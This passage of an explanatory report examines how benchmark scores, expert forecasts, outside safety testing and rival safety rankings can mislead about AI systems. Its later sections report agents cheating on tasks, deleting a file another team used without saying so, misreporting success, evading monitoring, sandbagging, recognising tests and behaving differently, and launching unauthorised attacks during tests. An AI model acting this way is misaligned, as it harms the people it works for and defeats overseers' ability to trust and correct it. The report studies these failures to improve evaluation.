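Experts made a similar mistake about programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In the trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

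The researchers asked the developers to predict the effect of AI beforehand and to estimate it afterwards. They also collected forecasts from 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, and offered them more money for more accurate answers.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 61 minutes |
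| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The plausible range for the measured result is 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown may have been small, but all four average estimates were well outside that range.

The developers could usually tell a long task from a short one, and their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. Judging the effect of AI is harder, because a developer can't do the same task for the first time both with and without AI and compare the times.

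Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write requests, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well, where they presumably needed less help.

Becker and colleagues don't claim that AI slows down programmers in general. The projects they studied averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and they think AI could save a lot of time on a small new project or on unfamiliar code.

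### Why the later figures are less certain

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers' tasks took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

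METR believes the true gains were probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One participant finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. The trial therefore probably missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more developers. It calls the new data very weak evidence about how much the effect of AI has changed since the first trial.

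Surveys don't have this problem, but they again rely on people to judge their own speed accurately. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said AI had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. Both could be true if people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as building a dashboard they could have managed without.

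Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two of the questions. METR found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

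Company records suggest another way developers can be right about their own speed but wrong about the overall benefit. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Developers became more productive at coding, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. When firms used AI agents, code review became a bottleneck because reviews took longer and more of the code needed changes. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes another study in which developers with AI wrote much more code without a matching increase in the software they released.

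### Code that passes the tests but not the review

A coding score also doesn't show whether a real project would accept a model's fixes. SWE-bench Verified counts a fix as correct if it passes automated tests. In a real project, the maintainers responsible for the code decide whether to accept a fix, and they may object to one that passes the tests.

METR (2026) compared the two standards by having four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 fixes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 fixes by human developers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers were not told which model or person had written each fix.

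The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human fixes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

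Some rejected fixes broke other parts of the code or didn't solve the problem. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Yao and colleagues found that only 7.6% of a newer model's passes on this benchmark were false, but they looked only for wrong behaviour, while the maintainers also judged qualities that automated tests don't measure. The newer model may also have been better.

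METR also estimated how long a task each model could complete half the time, with length measured by how long a human would need.

| Model | Judged by automated tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

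These times are rough estimates because the benchmark's tasks cover too narrow a range of lengths. METR is confident only that the tests greatly overstate them. But GPT-5 ranked second by one standard and tied for last by the other, which fits METR's finding that its code was worse than the Claude models' code. A buyer who trusted the ranking but not the scores themselves could still have picked the wrong model.

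The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, because each had one attempt, whereas a human developer can respond to a reviewer's comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems.

### Failed tests were a better guide

The tests predicted the maintainers' decisions much better when a fix failed than when it passed. The maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 of the benchmark's tasks, and found a valid fix for only one task.

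METR didn't choose these fixes at random, and even a random sample of 27 tasks would be too small to rule out a true error rate as high as 19%. OpenAI found many more faulty tests when it audited the same benchmark, though it looked at tasks that its o3 model often failed. OpenAI explains that such tests can be too strict because the projects' developers wrote them to check one particular change, not every good solution. On METR's evidence, a low score is a fairly good sign that maintainers would reject most of a model's fixes, but a high score is a weaker sign that they would accept them.

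### Forecasting and inspecting

METR's first trial found that AI slowed developers down, although benchmark scores and expert forecasts had both suggested it would speed them up. The leading models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, and both groups of outside experts predicted that AI would save more than a third of developers' time. Many of the machine-learning experts had probably seen such scores, and if so, their forecasts were not fully independent of the benchmarks.

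The maintainers disagreed with the benchmark because they inspected the code and saw faults that the tests did not check for. Some of OpenAI's expert testers also felt that something was off about a GPT-4o update whose measurements looked good, and the company later withdrew it. Experts can add information that a score lacks if they have examined a system's work, but their guesses about its general usefulness may add very little.

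### How far experts agree about AI's work

However, experts who inspect the same work often disagree. HealthBench, the test built on health conversations, includes many physicians' judgements of whether an answer met a given criterion, for use in checking automatic graders. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases, most of them judged by two physicians, and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5%.

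Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about those in between. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict or lenient they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance.

The odds of disagreement were also about 2.5 times higher when a conversation lacked important details or was ambiguous. Real uncertainty in medical knowledge made no measurable difference. Clearer test cases should therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because missing details and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

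Experts in other professions disagree as well. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals from 44 occupations compare AI models' work with a human expert's, without labels showing which was which. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average, and grading one comparison took over an hour. A grader gave 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was better and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders' scores is

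agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|

Two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time on average, and an automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. Tossing a coin would give 50% agreement if there were no ties, so neither figure is especially high.

Experts agreed most when grading the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. Expert grading is therefore least consistent for the strongest models, which most buyers want to compare. The automatic grader also agreed less with the experts on strong OpenAI models, and the researchers suspect that it favoured work like its own.

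### Why disagreement between experts limits every score

If two experts disagree about an answer, any score for that answer must differ from the verdict of at least one of them. This puts a ceiling on how well any score can match the experts. If two experts agree on a share *a* of cases, then

highest possible average agreement with the experts = (1 + a) / 2

Suppose two physicians judge 100 answers and agree on 76. A perfect grader could match both physicians on those 76. On each of the other 24, it can match only one, so it can agree with each physician on at most 88 answers on average. The same kind of limit applies to GDPval, although GDPval allows ties. The table includes *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench in which two physicians judged the same 911 items.

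| Test | Agreement between experts | Ceiling for any score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 70.8% | 85.4% |
| JHealthBench-L | 75.6% | 87.8% |
| HealthBench | about 78% | about 89% |

The Japanese test's answer key illustrates the ceiling. After the test's makers settled the disputed items, the final key scored 0.858 against one physician and 0.898 against the other on a closely related measure of agreement. The average is 0.878, so even the official answers didn't match the physicians much better than the formula allows.

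The ceiling applies to single answers. An average over hundreds of answers can still be precise, though it also reflects any preference that all the experts share.

A grader can also agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other, without knowing more than they do. Suppose 80% of physicians would approve an answer. A program that approves it will match a randomly chosen physician 80% of the time, but two randomly chosen physicians will agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The program does better because it always gives the most common verdict. A similar effect may explain why, in *MeditronFO* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 for agreement with HealthBench's physicians, while the physicians scored 0.672 for agreement with each other.

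Those scores give equal weight to criteria that an answer met and criteria that it didn't. Simple agreement would be a poor measure here, because the physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of their judgements. A program that marked every criterion as met would agree with them 77% of the time, almost as often as they agree with each other.

Researchers now often accept an automatic grader if it does about as well as a physician. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), for example, a grader can qualify by doing at least as well as the lower quartile of three senior physicians, each compared with the others. This rule is sensible when there is no better standard, but it is easier to pass when the physicians disagree more.

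### Almost half of one set of jobs and 2.5% of another

The choice of jobs in a benchmark can affect scores more than disagreement between graders does. In GDPval, experts judged work by Claude Opus 4.1 to be at least as good as the human expert's 47.6% of the time. The Remote Labor Index uses almost the same standard for freelance projects, but at its release the best AI agent met that standard on 2.5% of them.

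GDPval's tasks come with full instructions and all the necessary files, and many call for documents, spreadsheets or slides. The freelance projects include architecture, animation and 3D design. A claim that AI nearly matches professionals could therefore be fair for GDPval's tasks and badly wrong for the freelance projects. The success rate on those projects has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

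A high rank also doesn't mean a model is good enough for a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on work that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

A benchmark can be a better guide for choosing between two models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. The Fable 5 group was about 1.8 times as fast, taking about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the other group reached in eight. Fable 5 also had the highest success rate yet measured on the Remote Labor Index, so in this case the model with the record score was more useful to people.

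Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI. This avoids the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial, but it also means the result can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. The pilot covered only one task, and a new model should be easier to tell apart from an older one than from its closest rival.

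## Outside safety testing and rival safety rankings

Researchers can check a coding score by watching people use the model, but they can't check a safety test this way when the possible harm is serious, because the test is meant to prevent that harm. Buyers and governments rely instead on third-party evaluators, who often test a model before its release. Several new rankings also compare models on safety.

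### Three kinds of outside testing

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways the company uses outsiders. In one, called independent evaluation, another organisation tests an early version of a model with its own methods. These organisations examined whether GPT-5 could work alone for long periods, deceive people or undermine their oversight, plan laboratory work, and attack computer systems.

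In a methodology review, outsiders check the company's own experiments. OpenAI chose this approach for gpt-oss, which anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI retrained it for harmful purposes to measure how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Reviewers spent several weeks on the methods and evidence, and OpenAI published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. A review was a sensible choice because few organisations outside the large labs could have repeated the experiment, but the reviewers didn't repeat the measurements themselves.

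OpenAI also asks specialists to try a model on tasks from their own field and answer a survey. For GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, biology specialists used a version that never refuses a request. They scored how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. Their scores for novices are partly forecasts. A real novice might gain less than a specialist expects, because the Oxford trial of medical advice showed that users can fail to get knowledge out of a model that has it.

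A company could truthfully call any of this work outside assessment. Readers need to know which kind it was, because a specialist's survey answers are much weaker evidence about a model's limits than weeks of independent attempts to find them.

### Which version the testers see

OpenAI normally gives testers a version intended for the public, and it grants deeper access when a test needs it. Some testers of GPT-5 had the model both with and without its safety measures. This let them examine what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards and how hard getting around them would be. If testers had only the protected version, a reassuring result would hold only as long as the safeguards worked.

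Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This can reveal sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. When a model fails a dangerous task, the answer alone doesn't show whether it is sandbagging or unable to do the task.

Outsiders who test a model before release usually work on an early version, and further training can change how it behaves. As the Maverick episode showed, customers can learn little from a score if the developer releases a different model from the one tested. Test reports should therefore identify the exact version tested, and testers should repeat at least some of their tests on the released version.

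### Who can block a report

OpenAI requires outside assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements. One of the contract extracts it has published requires testers to submit research for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the extract doesn't limit OpenAI's right to refuse approval to those grounds.

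The same extract treats the outputs of unreleased models, and anything a tester discovers by using them, as confidential. If OpenAI never released a model, a tester would need OpenAI's permission to tell the public what was wrong with it. Under another, less strict extract, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except those covering trade secrets, and researchers may publish non-commercial work based on the version that OpenAI released to everyone.

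METR has published a report on GPT-5 under these arrangements, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has published one on o1. So OpenAI doesn't block every report, but the public sees only the ones that came out and can't tell from them how often OpenAI has refused permission or asked for changes.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the result. That removes the most direct temptation in Bolton and colleagues' model of credit ratings, in which an agency loses its fee if it gives an honest bad rating. But a tester may still want to be invited back. In the Gujarat audit trial, random assignment and a central pool of money kept plants from choosing and paying their own auditors. OpenAI's arrangements have no equivalent.

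Some of these limits have good reasons. A thief could do a lot of harm with a stolen version that never refuses, and a detailed account of a successful attack could help other attackers. Developers also wouldn't share the confidential information that testers need if testers could publish all of it.

These reasons justify removing secrets and dangerous details from a report, but they are weaker grounds for letting the developer decide whether the conclusion appears. A contract could let the company remove specific passages while guaranteeing the tester's right to publish its overall finding and the number of passages removed. OpenAI could still correct factual errors by publishing a reply.

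### "Tested by" and "found safe by"

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether the model would attack off-limits targets when asked only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. The institute ran the tests in a simulation, so the model could do no real damage, and switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust. "Tested by the UK government before release" would therefore be true of GPT-6 Astra, but a reader could wrongly take it to mean that the tests found the model safe.

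On its launch page, OpenAI called the same model the best aligned in the world. Both statements could be true, since a model could do worse on this kind of test and better on most others. The test was also run with the filters off, so the result shows what the model attempts, not what customers would usually see it do. Still, the result is a good reason to ask which tests support OpenAI's broader claim before accepting it.

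AISI published its findings on 28 September, 19 days after Artificial Analysis published the model's benchmark scores. Even the results of an outside test done before release may therefore be published too late to help people who choose a model in its first weeks.

### What a short test can miss

The time allowed for testing matters because rare behaviour takes many attempts to find. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, a tester has about a 61% chance of missing it in 50 runs and about a 5% chance in 300. A tester with only a few days may have to choose between many short tasks and a few long ones, though some serious failures by agents may appear only in long tasks.

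Computing budgets have a similar effect. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI test in which models attacked a simulated computer network. When AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at the highest limit, so the test did not establish the most the models could do.

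A low success rate can also mislead if attempts are cheap. If an attack works 5% of the time and each attempt costs $20, an attacker would spend $400 on average for one success, which might be very little compared with the damage. OpenAI recommends that testers report this expected cost where they can.

Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, keeps track of its work and lets it try again after a mistake. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's own network tests when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model could keep using it. But when Arena tested 21 combinations of models and harnesses on coding, it reported that success rates were sometimes similar even when the harness changed the cost significantly.

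OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own coding product. A stronger harness, the software a model runs in, makes the model look more capable. That helps OpenAI in a ranking but counts against it in a test for dangerous abilities, so the request is reasonable in a safety test. In a comparison between companies, testers would need to give every model the same harness or an equally good one.

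### Results that need correcting

Even with enough time, testers can misread a score. In the playbook, OpenAI recommends that every report explain how the testers checked for five problems. The table shows how each would affect a test of ability.

| Problem | What happens | Effect on the measured ability |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The model gets credit through a shortcut | Too high |
| Contamination | The model has seen the answers or can look them up | Too high |
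| Refusals | The model declines to do the task | Too low |
| Broken tasks | A correct solution fails, or no solution is possible | Usually too low |
| Sandbagging | The model fails on purpose | Too low |

In a test for dangerous abilities, scores that are too low are the bigger worry, because they make the model look safer than it is.

These corrections can be large. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some tasks, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The estimate depends on a judgment about which successes were genuine, so a reader needs both numbers and the reasons for the difference.

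The playbook also helps separate claims that readers often confuse. A test may try to find the most a model can do, compare several models under the same conditions, or measure how well safeguards resist an attack, and each of these needs a different set-up. OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test a model's tendency to misbehave, although that is what many people mean when they ask whether a model is safe.

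### Auditors under the White House accord

Outside checks of AI companies may soon become more routine in the United States. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and to hire outside auditors by 31 December. These steps put into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

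The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. An auditor hired on the last permitted day would start work a month before the standards to check against were due. The deadlines also don't specify whether auditors will test models or only inspect procedures, whether a company can block an unfavourable report, or what happens after one.

AI companies hire their own auditors, so the arrangement is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its reformed one. AI companies may have more to lose from a dishonest audit than a textile plant did, and their auditors may be more careful. But "independently audited" will be weak evidence of safety until the public knows what the auditors examined and how often they found problems.

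### How the safety rankings keep score

Rankings avoid one weakness of individual reports by applying the same method to many models. But they disagree about what to count as safe.

Arena's Alignment Index draws on real users' sessions with agents, with an average of about 3,300 sessions per model. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored among the highest, and Arena found that alignment had improved from one generation of models to the next.

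The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It scores 20 models by the share of runs in which they cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan designed and keeps private.

Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

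An average over 25 scenarios can hide very different patterns. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated 4% of the time in all of them. A buyer could avoid the first model's cheating by not using it for that kind of task, but the second model would carry a small risk of cheating on any task.

On the same day, Artificial Analysis introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that tries common tricks for getting around refusals (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The harmless requests matter because a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. The index doesn't measure whether an agent will delete the wrong file while doing permitted work.

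The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, ranks companies instead of models. A panel of experts grades each company on its safety practices, which can include things that no test of a model would reveal, such as its plans for an emergency. But a company's good grade is weak evidence about any one of its models. The NeurIPS trials also suggest that a different panel could give noticeably different grades.

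| Ranking | What it compares | What it counts | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena's Alignment Index | Models | Failures such as deleting files without permission or inventing checks | Real users' tasks |
| Gray Swan's cheating benchmark | Models | Share of runs with cheating | Private scenarios |
| Artificial Analysis' Safety Index | Models | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | Public tests and one new test |
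| Future of Life Institute's index | Companies | Safety practices | Experts' grades |

A model could come first in one of these rankings and last in another, and both rankings could be correct. There is no obvious way to combine them into one safety score, because someone would have to decide how many deleted files are as bad as one answer about a chemical weapon.

### Why Grok 4.7 did well on Arena and badly at Gray Swan

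Arena's and Gray Swan's rankings of agents seem to contradict each other about SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Grok was among Arena's best models but cheated in 50.9% of Gray Swan's runs. Only Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often, at 62.8%.

| Model | Place in Arena's Alignment Index | Cheating in Gray Swan's runs |
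|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Among the highest | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Among the highest | 50.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Among the highest | 1.1% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol |

Both rankings list Grok 4.7, so the conflict doesn't come from confusing an older model with a newer one. But the same model could cheat more or less often with a different harness, set of tools or level of reasoning.

The rankings disagree mainly about Grok. Claude Opus 5.5 did well in both, and OpenAI's Sol models probably did too, although Arena's and Gray Swan's figures are for different versions.

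The most likely explanation is that Gray Swan measures what a model does when it has a chance to cheat, while Arena's results also depend on how often that chance arises. A model that often cheats when it can could therefore still score well on Arena if it does ordinary work well. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 2% of ordinary sessions offer a chance to cheat. A model that cheats in half of those sessions and makes other serious mistakes in another 4% of all sessions would have a or total failure rate of 5%. It would rank above a model that almost never cheats but makes other serious mistakes in 6% of sessions.

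The tasks people bring to Arena make this plausible. In one week of agent sessions that Arena described, about a quarter used no tools, and only 41% ran commands on a computer. Writing code made up 17.5% of tasks, fixing code 8.9%, and planning and brainstorming 10.6%. An agent helping someone brainstorm has few chances to delete a file or tamper with a test.

Cheating may also be harder to notice in real work. Gray Swan writes its scenarios, so it knows where the shortcuts are, but an Arena user who gets a program that seems to work may never find out that the agent switched off a failing test.

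But the two measures overlap too much for this to be a complete answer. Both count deleting things without permission, and an agent that cheats may well claim to have done work it skipped, which Arena also counts. To settle the question, someone would have to find the Arena sessions that offered a shortcut and check how often Grok took it.

Until then, Gray Swan's result is the better guide for a company that plans to leave agents alone with automated checks, because shortcuts are common in that setting. Arena's is more relevant to everyday tasks with a person watching, but it would be unwise to dismiss a cheating rate of 50.9% because of Arena's ranking. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that cheating on minor tasks is a warning of cheating on more serious ones. Research that Anthropic published in August gives this some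 support. As InternetUA notes, it found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce, found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it couldn't convert. These rates are far below Grok's 50.9%, but they come from other models and from tasks that weren't designed to tempt them to misbehave. At that rate, a team running 100 sessions a day would still get about two serious misreports daily.

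### When a model recognises a test

All these tests rely on a model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would fail on purpose when a high score might lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third. But in 52% of the samples with this incentive, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the samples without it (cited in OpenAI's playbook).

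The model may have answered honestly because it is honest, or because it suspected that the testers were looking for dishonesty. The result is still mildly reassuring, because the model also hardly ever failed in the other 48% of samples, which showed no sign of this suspicion. But it may have been suspicious in some of those samples without writing it down.

A simple formula shows how much awareness can distort a result:

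measured rate = (1 − a) × u + a × t

Here *a* is the share of tests that the model recognises, *u* is how often it misbehaves in tests it doesn't recognise, and *t* is how often it misbehaves in tests it does. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time in real use and in tests it doesn't recognise, but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises half the tests, the measured rate is 10%. A newer model that recognises 80% of them, but is otherwise the same, would have a measured rate of 4% and look much safer, although it would behave no better in real use.

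A model that thinks it is being tested may also behave worse than it otherwise would, if it believes that its actions have no real consequences. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models acted against real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. It is therefore uncertain how well these incidents predict Claude's behaviour in ordinary work, but they are good evidence that telling a model it is in a simulation is not a safeguard.

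Testers try to reduce models' awareness of being tested by making tests more realistic. UK AISI built a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used simulated work of this kind to test whether four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would sabotage safety research. The study confirmed no sabotage. It also measured the models' tendency and ability to tell tests from real use, and found that some models raised the possibility of a test unprompted more often than others. Two models with no confirmed sabotage may therefore deserve different amounts of trust.

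### One incident and two explanations

A 2026 testing incident at UK AISI shows how hard it can be to tell better behaviour from better recognition of tests. During a routine cybersecurity test, AI agents took what the institute calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off their safety filters. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that it had not told them to stay off the internet.

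The agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the 19 actions, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Investigators found no real-world harm, and AISI cautioned that the set-up didn't reflect commercial use. Anthropic accepted that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed.

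The researchers were not sure when the agents understood that their actions were real. This matters for judging the model, since knowingly attacking a stranger is worse than misjudging the limits of an exercise. But the stranger would suffer the same damage either way, so it matters less for judging the risk.

AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree about why newer models behaved better in later tests. Users of the new models would benefit if the cause was better training, but the improvement might disappear in real use if the models had instead become better at recognising tests.

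In simulations by Anthropic, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The size of this drop helps to show whether test awareness could explain it. Suppose Mythos 5 never recognised the simulation, and Mythos 5.1 is just as aggressive but behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise about 63% of the simulations to produce the whole drop. If it recognised only 20%, awareness could lower the rate no further than 64%, and something else, such as better training, would have to explain the rest.

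Researchers could estimate that share by reading the model's reasoning, though they would miss cases where it recognised a test without writing so. They could also compare its behaviour in more and less realistic versions of the same test. If the better behaviour came from training, it should persist as the test becomes harder to recognise.

Even a rate of 30% is high, whichever explanation is right. But it comes from simulations designed to provoke harmful actions, so it doesn't mean that Mythos 5.1 would cause severe harm in 30% of ordinary tasks. Newer models don't always do better. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked unauthorised targets more often than its predecessors.

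Monitoring real use avoids much of the problem, because real use looks less like a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and real use alongside fixed tests and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. But monitoring can detect a harmful action only once the model has attempted it, and outsiders rarely see a company's records.

More outside tests could help settle the dispute over the newer Claude models, if testers can get access. After the incident, Anthropic paused some external cybersecurity tests while it tightened its controls, and eWeek reports that it has kept its latest Claude model out of AISI's pre-release testing.

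## Tests that these signals would have to pass

Psychologists have long had to judge tests without a ground truth, because nobody can directly observe a person's anxiety or intelligence. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to do this. If everyone agrees on the outcome that matters, a researcher can check whether scores predict it. If everyone agrees that a list of tasks fully defines the quality being tested, a fair sample of those tasks is enough. If people agree on neither, the researcher has to work out what else should be true if the test measures what its makers intended, and then check whether it is.

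Suppose a psychologist designs a test of proneness to anxiety. People with high scores sweat more when told they have failed an exam (a correlation of 0.50), and their friends tend to rate them as tense (0.45). The test might instead measure ambition, since ambitious students might also sweat at bad news, but that becomes a poor explanation if scores have almost no relation to people's career aims or social class. Cronbach and Meehl call such a web of linked predictions a nomological network. They require the predictions to be public and capable of failing, so a plausible story about why a test ought to work isn't enough.

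Psychologists often skip this work too. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

The table applies their approach, with some later additions, to rankings and opinions of AI systems.

| Test | How to run it without ground truth | What counts as failure | Has anyone tried it? |
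|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Repeat the measurement, or enter one model twice | Results change more than the margins of error allow | Yes. Identical copies on Arena finished five places apart, but within their margins |
| Coverage of the construct | Have two teams write tasks from one definition | The two sets of tasks rank models differently | In part. Other questions meant for the same use often gave a different order |
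| Agreement with different methods | Measure one quality in two very different ways | The results are unrelated | Yes. Ability tests mostly pass, and many safety tests fail |
| Separation from other qualities | Compare scores with something they shouldn't depend on | Scores follow it closely | Yes. The safety tests ETHICS and TruthfulQA fail |
| Prediction of outcomes | Choose an outcome in advance and compare | Scores predict it no better than price or release date would | Rarely. Medical and coding scores overstated results in use |
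| Resistance to optimisation | Try to raise the score without improving the model | The score rises but other tests of the same quality don't | Yes. Nearly all the agent benchmarks that researchers attacked failed |
| Independence of judges | Have judges assess the same cases separately, and plant some errors | Judges share far more mistakes than chance would produce | Yes, for panels of AI judges, which failed |

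Nobody seems to have applied any of these tests to a published endorsement. An endorser usually gives one opinion about one named product, and most of the tests need many opinions.

### Repeatability and Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 models answer easy questions. The researchers, all at Google, wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

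Most benchmarks report the chance that a single attempt is right. Kelly and colleagues also report the chance that a model gets 16 attempts right in a row, four at each question in a family. If *c* of the six attempts at a question were right, the chance that four of them, picked at random, are all right is

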